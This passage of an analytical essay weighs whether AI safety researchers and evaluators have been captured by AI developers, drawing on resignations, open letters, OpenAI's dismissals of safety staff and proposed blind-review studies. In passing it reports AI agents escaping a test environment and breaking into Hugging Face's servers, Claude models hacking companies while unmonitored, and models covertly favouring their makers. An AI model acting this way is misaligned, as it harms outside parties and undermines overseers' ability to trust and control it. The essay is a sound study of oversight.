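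Influence can also change direction. A movement might supply a company's founders and first employees, and the company might then grow until its salaries, models and prestige shape what the movement considers reasonable. *What just happened?* (2026) makes a similar critique from inside the community. It describes a "pragmatic" camp that accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well but almost never objected when those arguments were misused. It links this to a wider reluctance to challenge powerful institutions, and says the community hardly criticised AI companies until recently. One of the few early exceptions it mentions is Alexander's objection to OpenAI.

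Capture may not fully explain this reluctance, because the essay calls the commitment strategic as well as emotional. People who hope to influence a company from within have a reason to avoid criticising it, whether or not they admire it. Either way, developers face less criticism, so the harm to the public may be much the same.

### Who takes the jobs?

Much of the difference between insiders and outsiders could come from who chooses to join AI developers. Several developer employees interviewed by Field and colleagues said that "deep believers" often leave academia for these companies. Academics who expect AI to soon transform the world have more reason to move than those who expect progress to stall, so company staff would be more worried about rapid progress even if their employers had no influence on them.

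A second filter concerns remedies, since people who think it is wrong to build frontier AI mostly don't apply for jobs building it. Carlsmith thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence but considered it acceptable to join Anthropic. Someone with the same fears who considered it unacceptable would have stayed away. A survey of Anthropic's staff would then find many frightened people who support building at the frontier, but this would not show that Anthropic had persuaded them to support it.

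For each employee this is convergence, but it can still distort what governments hear, because officials who consult developers' staff will rarely meet an equally qualified person who refused to work there on principle. The same selection affects outside evaluators when they recruit from developers. It may also affect them directly, since someone who thinks evaluations help legitimise dangerous companies is unlikely to become an evaluator.

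Selection and capture can also reinforce each other. A new employee might only slightly favour building AI, then become much more confident after two years among colleagues who all made the same choice.

### Experts who reject the premises

Many experts share neither the fear nor the assumptions behind it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who considered it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

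The founders of the company Mechanize reject the argument more directly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the safety community has no standard argument or central text for a critic to answer. A reader replied that it is a mistake to demand only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand. If the fear rests largely on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, it is harder to say that everyone converged because the evidence persuaded them, and common origin becomes a more likely explanation. However, evaluators now have more evidence to cite, such as the unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took during a British government test.

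The sceptics aren't neutral either, since people who sell AI have an obvious reason to believe that it's safe. LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and the Mechanize essay opens by saying that critics think Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

Views on an intelligence explosion may also differ by country. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly consider one impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies are more interested in applications. Participants with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism. Researchers in these countries can read the same papers as people in San Francisco, so evidence alone probably doesn't explain who is worried. But they may have had less contact with the most advanced models. Field and colleagues also call their international comparison speculative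 because it rests on so few interviews.

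## What do open disagreements and departures show?

People with close ties to AI developers have criticised them publicly many times since 2024, and a few gave up jobs or shares to do so. This would be surprising if developers had captured the field completely. But most of these critics agreed with their employers that AI could be catastrophic. They objected to a company's behaviour, its opposition to particular laws, or its decision to keep building AI.

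### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which it had set up the year before to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, left without criticising it and said he was confident it would build safe AI. But Jan Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

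Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and Sutskever founded a company to build a safe superintelligence, so neither man had turned against building powerful AI. Leike's resignation is good evidence that he hadn't adopted OpenAI's outlook, but it can't show whether he later adopted Anthropic's.

OpenAI had dismissed another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account that he wrote a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Aschenbrenner says human resources gave him an official warning for this, and that the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and has denied that it dismissed him for the concerns he raised. Mowshowitz thinks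 it sounds as if OpenAI treated anything short of blind loyalty as a threat, but this relies on Aschenbrenner's account of conversations that outsiders didn't hear.

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories wanted companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to let staff raise those concerns anonymously with the board and regulators. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

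Platformer complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. That is a fair criticism, but the group was protesting confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI had only just dropped its non-disparagement terms. OpenAI had responded to the earlier departures by creating a Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* points out that many of the committee's members already sat on the company's board.

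OpenAI's safety leadership changed again when Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on catastrophic risks, moved to another role. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published by Obsolete, quotes a former senior employee who said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Obsolete also notes that Brundage broke with Altman over China when he left. Brundage wanted the US and China to cooperate on AI safety, and warned that treating their competition as zero-sum makes people more likely to cut corners.

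### Staff who backed SB 1047

In September 2024 some employees of AI companies publicly supported a bill that their employers opposed. More than a hundred current and former staff of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and protected employees who reported serious risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month.

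Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already accused Altman of calling for regulation in general and then opposing an actual bill. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position.

Signing took more courage at some companies than at others. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so Anthropic employees who signed went only slightly further than their employer. Serving OpenAI or Meta employees who signed were asking the state to overrule their company. Former employees had less to lose, but the headline number of signatories combines them with serving staff.

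Still, the letter is some of the best evidence against capture. Regulatory capture is ultimately about regulation, and its signatories asked for rules that much of the industry was trying to stop. The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is much weaker evidence of independence, although over a thousand employees signed it, because the OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their company's leadership. OpenAI publicly supported the idea of developing tools to pace AI, and its chief research officer and head of safety signed the statement, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

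### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a much larger audience. Coxon was not a safety researcher. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote on X that both companies were racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

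Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but didn't accuse either of faking it. He thought researchers saw the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and he left the industry altogether.

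Leaving Anthropic after four months cost Coxon money, because employees have to stay for six before their shares vest, as he told Mills (2026) for *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but they don't make his criticism less credible, because attacking OpenAI could only reduce their value.

Coxon also told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." So when he called Anthropic irresponsible, he was mainly objecting to its decision to race rather than reporting misconduct he had witnessed.

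Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company wasn't clearly on track to solve it.

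Hubinger and Coxon therefore agreed about most of the facts that outsiders found shocking. But Coxon thought Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger thought it was doing its best. They also disagreed about whether someone with their shared beliefs should keep working there.

Amodei agreed with much of it too. The blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that he then published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. This goes a little too far, because how quickly OpenAI or a Chinese company would overtake a more cautious Anthropic is a factual question, though a hard one. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about both, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

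Many of Coxon's former colleagues seem to have shared his worries. In an internal Anthropic chat seen by The New York Times, one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described how AI staff had used encrypted chats and private dinners to organise. Some had urged executives to pause development. A safety researcher at OpenAI publicly called on companies to slow down but did not resign.

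This suggests that there is more disagreement inside the companies than public statements show, and that some staff stay quiet out of caution rather than loyalty.

Politicians quickly took up Coxon's complaint. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of AI companies, as members considered a package of AI safeguards.

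### The dismissals at OpenAI

The next dispute began with a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

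The three responded on 8 October with a four-page letter. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's latest model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting back METR's access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak up. They urged the company to bring in outside evaluators, as it had promised, and to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models.

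Each of them also gave their own account of the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

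OpenAI rejected this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company cited "a thorough investigation" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't give specifics.

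Outsiders can't tell who is right. A developer has good reasons to protect its secrets, and employers often say little about why they dismissed someone. Korbak and Wang said they were given different reasons, which could mean that they broke different rules or that OpenAI was looking for grounds to remove them. The strongest version of the fear about METR didn't come true, since OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other assessors, though on weaker terms than Altman had pledged.

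Even if the researchers' account is accurate, this is evidence of material pressure and not of cultural capture, since fear of losing a job also affects employees who dislike the company. If OpenAI did dismiss them for siding with outsiders, that would suggest they had not adopted the company's outlook.

The dismissals may also have affected how OpenAI's remaining staff deal with evaluators. Suppose Korbak's successor has to decide whether to tell METR about an embarrassing test result that METR hasn't asked for. Having seen what happened to Korbak, they might wait for permission, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely true. METR's staff, not knowing about the result, could then reach a more favourable conclusion in good faith.

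### Critics who work with company staff

Some outside researchers collaborate with developers' employees and still criticise the companies. On 28 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, published the paper on intelligence explosions they had written with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others. The next day they criticised the companies at a press briefing in Washington. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

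He said that some of the models companies use internally before release hadn't gone through much safety testing and ran with safeguards against hacking turned off. He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't say which. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't reflect how the companies have used the model.

So co-authorship doesn't have to make researchers polite. However, the companies had already admitted some of this. OpenAI had disclosed that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the usual safety monitoring when they hacked three companies. A critic risks losing less goodwill by repeating an admission than by revealing something new. Chan still went beyond what the companies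 had conceded by using their admissions as a reason to distrust what they publish.

Chan and Manning also depend less on developers than evaluators do. Policy researchers may have to find a new co-author if they annoy one, but an evaluator who annoys a developer could lose access to a model that only the developer can provide.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer whom many safety researchers read, doesn't need access to AI developers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he praises the company for taking stands that hurt it and for a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He shares most of Anthropic's fears about AI, but he criticises the draft bill it circulated in Congress because it would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

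### What people disputed and what it cost them

| Critics | Main dispute | Position at the time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, 2024 | OpenAI's conduct | Leaving | His job, though he soon joined Anthropic |
| Right to warn signatories, 2024 | Companies' secrecy | Current and former staff | Possible breach of confidentiality terms |
| SB 1047 signatories, 2024 | Public policy | Current and former staff | None known |
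| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Racing to build superintelligence | Leaving | His job and unvested Anthropic shares |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Whether Anthropic is ready | Inside | None known |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | OpenAI's conduct | Inside, then dismissed | Their jobs, for disputed reasons |
| Chan and Manning, 2026 | Companies' conduct and candour | Outside | None known |

None of these disputes is mainly about the size of the risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% alarmed many readers, but it was hardly dissent at a company whose chief executive agreed with most of Coxon's warning. An Anthropic employee who thought the danger was negligible might have been more at odds with colleagues. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan is better evidence of independence, because it described a failure in his own area of work. He also made it less than two months before Anthropic filed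 to sell shares to the public.

Coxon is the only person in the table whose main objection was to building at the frontier under present conditions, and he made it after leaving. People still working at a developer more often asked for laws, better preparation or a slower pace. Selection alone could produce this pattern, since people who want their employer to stop completely rarely stay.

The losses are also hard to compare. Coxon gave up shares that were due in two months and could have been worth a lot, but a skilled AI researcher of 27 can find other work. Outsiders don't know of any losses among the SB 1047 signatories, but a missed promotion wouldn't appear in any public account, and those who were still employees may have been worried when they signed.

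People can make dissent easier by preparing for it. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he planned to keep his lifestyle modest enough that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* acknowledges that some risk of distorted incentives remained. One reader asked why he was taking shares at all, since his job might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Refusing them would have been a stronger safeguard. But if Carlsmith keeps to his plan, staying will be better evidence of what he believes than it would be for a colleague who can't afford to leave.

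### Does dissent count against capture?

Open disagreement counts against complete capture. If developers had shaped the outlook of everyone around them, Anthropic's head of alignment science wouldn't have announced that the company had no plan for superintelligence, and OpenAI's staff wouldn't have supported a bill that their employer opposed. Banking before 2008 also had critics, such as Rajan, but few of them were current employees who said in public that their own bank might destroy the economy.

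Few careful critics allege complete capture, though, and dissent is weaker evidence against partial capture. An evaluator could think that a company underpays its safety team, supports the wrong bill and might cause a catastrophe, and still review its risk report leniently because a close friend wrote it. People who show independence on the questions they argue about in public can still defer to developers on matters they have never thought to question.

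Resignations also give outsiders little information about those who stay. Suppose five people a year leave a company of 1,000 because they think it should stop building AI. Perhaps 50 employees hold that view and 10% of them leave, or 500 hold it and 1% leave. Outsiders see five resignations in both cases. The departures also make the remaining staff's views slightly more uniform, so a company could become less critical of itself while the critics who left become more prominent.

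Coxon also wasn't a safety researcher, so his independence can't show that safety researchers are independent. He spent only four months at Anthropic, so its culture had little time to influence him, though three years in the industry is long enough to absorb some of its assumptions. Hubinger is more relevant on both counts, but his reply is harder to interpret.

### Why stay to build something so dangerous?

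Hubinger thinks that AI may well kill everyone, that nobody at his company knows how to prevent it, and that he should keep working there. This looks strange to people outside the industry. Stanciuc calls it a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody involved thinks they can stop alone without leaving the lead to whoever worries least about the danger.

That reasoning can be sincere and even correct. Suppose Anthropic stopped tomorrow and OpenAI and Google reached superintelligence six months later than otherwise. Stopping would be a mistake if Anthropic's safety work would have reduced the danger by more than the delay did. Those who stay also argue that if everyone worried about AI left the field, others would quickly take their places, and that a careful company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. On this view, Hubinger can do more good at Anthropic than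 Coxon can outside it, and he has shown that he can still speak frankly.

But a captured researcher would hold much the same view. It allows someone to accept every warning about AI and still conclude that their own employer should carry on. It is also the kind of belief that Kwak expected social influence to favour, because a safety researcher at a developer has a respectable argument for staying and strongly wants it to be right. Hearing colleagues repeat the argument every day would make it easier to believe, as would paranoia about rivals.

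The belief that rival developers would be more careless deserves particular suspicion. If Anthropic's staff think OpenAI would handle superintelligence worse, and OpenAI's staff think the same about Anthropic, at least one group is mistaken. Loyalty to colleagues could produce these opposing beliefs, and so could selection, since people tend to apply to the company they already consider the most responsible.

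Chief executives' responses to critics can also support either reading. Altman agreed with Leike in 2024 and Amodei agreed with Coxon in 2026, and both companies kept building. Perhaps they value criticism and have good reasons to continue. Agreeing with a critic may also be an easy way to absorb the criticism, which would be close to what Selznick called formal co-optation. Amodei did commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators in the month Coxon resigned, though the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon caused it. The commitment was a real concession, but it left the company free to do what he had objected to.

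## What observations would tell capture from convergence?

The most useful evidence would come from cases where capture and convergence predict different results. An evaluator who has been lenient because her friends work at Anthropic should become stricter when she doesn't know whose model she is judging, while one who was persuaded by the evidence should reach the same conclusion either way. Researchers could run several tests like this fairly cheaply. Yet in November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues still listed the effects of bias and conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgements as needing research.

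### How much of Carpenter's standard can critics meet?

An official's decisions can match an industry's wishes without capture. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that few studies have ruled out other explanations. The official may represent people who want the same thing, or may have sensible reasons for giving weight to particular features of a firm. The public's interest and the industry's may also coincide. These explanations could apply to METR's agreement with Anthropic. METR might reasonably trust a company that has shown it a lot of evidence, and the public gains as much as Anthropic from an accurate finding that a risk is low.

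Carpenter and Moss compare weak evidence of capture to a bitter argument between a father and son days before the father is murdered. The argument justifies investigating the son but not convicting him. A friendship between an evaluator and a developer's employee is evidence of this kind.

Carpenter and Moss want anyone alleging capture to define the public interest, show that decisions shifted away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Critics of AI safety researchers could probably define the public interest, at least for reviews of particular models. People disagree about whether pausing AI development would benefit the public, but hardly anyone thinks the public benefits when a reviewer endorses a safety claim that the evidence doesn't support. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of a law as the benchmark. Illinois's mandatory audits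 will provide such a benchmark for some reviews from 2028.

Showing a shift is harder. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that people can observe lobbying but not its influence, which is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done without the lobbying. Tai (2019) similarly separates influence from input, and doesn't count a decision that favours an industry if it reflects the public's own view.

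Capture is easier to test by experiment among AI safety researchers than among bank regulators. Carpenter's strategies for detecting capture all rely on observing what happened, since nobody can rerun a banking rule with different lobbyists. But a safety review starts from a written report, so an experimenter can give many reviewers the same report and vary one detail between copies, such as the company's name.

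Outsiders probably can't prove intent, which Carpenter and Moss require even for cultural capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate only if firms deliberately worked for it. Anthropic chose to have METR's staff in its offices, but that doesn't show it hoped to make them more lenient. Proving that would take something like an internal email proposing to soften evaluators by befriending them, which outsiders would see only after a leak or a lawsuit. The tests below could therefore show that a developer's influence changed people's judgement, but not that the developer meant it to.

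### What does each explanation predict?

The table treats capture and convergence as pure cases, although both could be partly true of the same person.

| Observation | Prediction under capture | Prediction under convergence | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before and after joining or leaving a developer | Views move towards the developer's after people join and partly return after they leave | Views were similar before people joined, and later changes follow the evidence | Individual accounts, such as Carlsmith's |
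| Judgements of associates' company and of a rival | Reviewers accept weaker evidence from their associates' company | Reviewers apply one standard to both | Published reviews of several developers, which differ in difficulty |
| Ratings with the developer's name hidden | Leniency towards the associates' company shrinks or vanishes | Ratings barely change | An audit that hid data but not the developer's name |
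| Positions on measures costly to developers | People with ties oppose measures that would hurt their associates' company | Positions match people's earlier beliefs, whichever company pays | The SB 1047 letter and public comments on AI policy |
| What reports omit | Reviewers accept omissions that mainly spare the developer embarrassment | Omissions match the stated reasons, such as security | METR's table of evidence it could and couldn't discuss |
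| Views of outsiders given the same confidential information | Outsiders reach harsher conclusions | Outsiders reach similar conclusions | Very little, because the information is confidential |

### Comparing developers and hiding their names

Researchers could compare how an outside evaluator treats developers it has close ties to with how it treats other developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by anyone else, but the same outside evaluators reviewed several developers.

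Researchers could test for capture by checking whether evaluators are more generous than independent graders towards companies where the evaluators have friends. The graders would judge how well the evidence supported each claim, without knowing who made it. Comparing the evaluators' verdicts on different companies wouldn't be enough, since one company's model may be safer than another's.

With so few evaluations, such a study could easily miss a small bias. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes a similar comparison of AI systems rather than people. Some models played down controversies about the companies that made them, but the bias was undetectable in normal conversations and appeared only in fairly large statistical tests. If reviewers' loyalty is equally subtle, nobody will find it by reading three or four METR reports closely.

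The same finding suggests caution in using an AI model to grade hundreds of safety reviews for leniency. A model from Anthropic might underrate the leniency of reviews that favored Anthropic. *Corporate Loyalty* advises researchers to use models from more than one company for politically sensitive work, or none at all.

Changing only the name on a report would be a cleaner test, because the evidence stays the same. Researchers could write short risk reports modelled on real ones and randomly label each one as Anthropic's, as OpenAI's or as anonymous. In a hypothetical result, reviewers with friends at Anthropic accept 50% of the anonymous reports and 70% of those labelled as Anthropic's, while reviewers without friends there accept 50% and 58%. Anthropic's name raises acceptance by 20 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. Those 8 points may reflect Anthropic's reputation,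 which a sensible reviewer could take into account, but the first group's additional 12 points would need a different explanation.

Friendship is the obvious candidate, but reviewers with friends at Anthropic may also want a job there or continued access to its models. The researchers would have to ask about both and see whether the 12 points remained among reviewers who wanted neither. They should also ask reviewers to guess which company wrote each anonymous report, because people in a small field may recognise a company from its tests or prose.

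Testers in audits described as "double blind" still know whose model they are testing. In August 2026 the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google wasn't allowed to see, while Google's assets stayed hidden from the testers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This protected both sides' secrets, but the testers knew the model was Gemini, so any feelings they had about Google could still have affected how they interpreted the results.

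### Costly positions, omissions and second opinions

Some rules hurt some developers more than others. Limits on very large training runs hurt the richest companies most, while limits on models that anyone can download hurt the companies that release them. If safety researchers with friends at one developer oppose only the rules that would hurt that developer, their general beliefs about regulation can't easily explain this pattern.

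Public comments on proposed policies are a promising source of evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies flood officials with technical material, which Wagner calls information capture. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

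This result is little evidence for or against cultural capture, which can occur without citations. Tran and colleagues also counted the evidence that commenters supplied but didn't record whether the commenters supported rules that would cost developers money. Other researchers could reuse the collection by picking out the comments from safety organisations, having people who don't know the commenters' names code each position, and comparing organisations that have close ties to developers with those that don't. Comments from before the ties began would also help.

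Omissions are harder to study, because somebody must see both the full report and the public one. That person could list everything the developer removed and ask security experts, who didn't know which company was involved, whether publishing each item would help an attacker or a competitor. A developer that removed many harmless but embarrassing items would be protecting its reputation. To test the evaluator for capture, that person would check whether the evaluator had objected to those removals.

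Sometimes evaluators never get the evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said outside testers it had commissioned had confirmed that its final safeguards blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had verified. A jailbreak is a way to get round a model's restrictions. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute hadn't been able to test the final version of the safeguards properly. A favourable view of them would then rest on trust in OpenAI, but the lack of access wouldn't show why anyone trusted it.

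Second opinions on the same confidential files would be the most informative of these comparisons, provided that researchers chose the outsiders well. If they all came from the AI safety community, they might agree with METR because they share its assumptions. Three groups of reviewers would help to separate the explanations:

- reviewers with close ties to the developer;
- reviewers from the same AI safety community without such ties;
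- experts from other fields, such as aviation safety or financial auditing, with technical help where they need it.

If only the reviewers with ties are lenient, that suggests capture. If both groups from the safety community are equally lenient and the experts from other fields are stricter, a common origin is the better explanation. If all three groups agree, they are probably responding to the evidence. The experts from other fields might also be stricter because they misunderstood the files, so the researchers would need to read their reasoning as well as their verdicts.

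Developers control access to those files. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this as a general problem in studying technology, since the data scientists need belong to companies that governments might regulate based on the results. A developer's refusal to take part would prevent the study but reveal little, because the developer might have good security reasons for refusing.

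Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for independent verification that would also produce some of the data. Developers would pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators, sometimes by rotation. If the rotation were close to random, researchers could compare evaluators with and without ties, much as the patent study used nearly random assignment. The fund would also set aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat.

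### How far should one observation change an opinion?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours capture over convergence. It is the probability of the observation if capture is true, divided by its probability if convergence is true. A ratio above 1 favours capture, a ratio below 1 favours convergence, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

Suppose 100 research fields are captured and another 100 have converged honestly. A field picked at random from these has a 50% chance of being captured. Now suppose that a safety researcher publicly resigns in 60 of the captured fields and 80 of the honest ones. A resignation is then 0.75 times as likely in a captured field as in an honest one. Of the 140 fields with a resignation, 60 are captured, so learning of a resignation lowers the chance of capture from 50% to about 43%. The change is small because a few people might well resign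 from a captured field too.

The test with hidden names could be far more informative. Suppose that in 50 of the captured fields but only 5 of the honest ones, reviewers are lenient towards their friends' company and the leniency disappears when researchers hide the names. The ratio is now 10. Of the 55 fields with this result, 50 are captured, so the result raises the chance of capture from 50% to about 91%.

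All of these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If a company's reputation alone would produce the same result in 25 of the honest fields, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance of capture to about 67%. It is therefore important to include reviewers who know the company's reputation but have no friends there. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who initially put the chance of capture at 10% would reach only about 53% after an observation with a ratio of 10.

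People can combine observations by multiplying their ratios, but only if the observations are independent. A resignation and a leniency gap that vanishes would together give 7.5, which raises the chance of capture from 50% to about 88%. If five people resign over the same dispute, their resignations may be little stronger evidence than one. Multiplying five ratios of 0.75 would then lower the chance of capture too far, from 50% to 19%.

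### A before-and-after comparison

Surveying researchers only once can't show whether working for a developer changed their minds. A better study would survey the same people before and after they joined, and would also follow a comparison group, because everyone's opinions may change as AI improves or politics shifts.

People who declined a job offer from the same developer are a good comparison, since the company wanted to hire them too. Imagine that 60% of each group support binding limits on AI development before the offers. Two years later, support has fallen to 45% among those who joined and 55% among those who declined:

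| Group | Before the offer | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the developer | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Declined the offer | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Difference | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |

Opinion fell by 5 points among the people who declined, which suggests how much it would have fallen anyway. Subtracting that from the 15-point fall among those who joined leaves 10 points to explain.

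This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if nobody had joined. That might be wrong even though they started at the same level, because some people may have accepted the offer because they were already losing faith in binding limits. Researchers could check by surveying people several times before any offers arrive. If the future employees' support was already falling faster, joining the developer does not explain all of the 10 points.

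The study would also need a lot of participants for such a small field. With 200 people in each group and no way to link a person's answers over time, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Linking each person's answers could reduce the margin to about six points if hardly anyone moved towards supporting limits. But participants would then have to trust the researchers with their names, or at least with a private code, and employees who fear a leak may refuse.

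### Could inside information explain the gap?

New employees also learn things that outsiders don't know. They might see unpublished tests in which the company's monitoring catches nearly every dangerous action, and sensibly decide that binding limits are less urgent than they had thought. If this evidence persuaded 10 in every 100, it would produce exactly the gap in the table. Friendship, admiration for colleagues, or owning shares could produce the same gap.

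Asking employees why they changed their minds won't establish whether the cause was capture or convergence. Baxter (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, doubts that people involved in regulation would acknowledge, or even notice, that their positions weren't the best ones for the public. An employee whose friends influenced her may sincerely say that the unpublished tests changed her mind.

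A better way to find out is to show the same confidential evidence to the people who declined the job and then ask them again about binding limits. If their support falls from 55% to 45%, the information is enough to explain the whole gap. If it stays at 55%, the information probably explains none of the gap. If it falls to 52%, the information accounts for 3 of the 10 points and leaves 7 to be explained by social influence, pay and anything else the study didn't measure.

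The briefing would have to be a fair sample of what employees learn. A developer choosing the files might leave out the worst results, and the outsiders would then become less worried only because they hadn't seen them. An independent body should select the evidence and present it in writing. If executives presented it in person, socializing with them could create the influence that the researchers were trying to rule out.

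The same act can also provide both information and influence. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which some industry efforts shift a policymaker's preferences and produce information that improves regulation. In the model, the chance to win the policymaker over can give the industry a reason to produce more information, so complete protection from capture isn't always best. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic may similarly become better informed and more sympathetic to the company. A study could then find that the evaluator had been captured without showing that the evaluator should leave.

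People who leave a developer provide another test, since they keep most of what they learned but no longer see their colleagues every day. If support for binding limits returned to 55% among former employees, inside information would be a poor explanation for its earlier fall. But losing the salary could also explain the return, and people often leave because they have already changed their minds. People who had to leave for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another country, would provide better evidence.

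Inside information can also count against the developer. An employee who discovers that safety tests are weaker than the public believes has good reason to worry more. If briefings made outsiders more supportive of limits while employees with the same information became less supportive, the case for social or financial influence would be much stronger than the original 10 points suggested.

### Can the theory be refuted?

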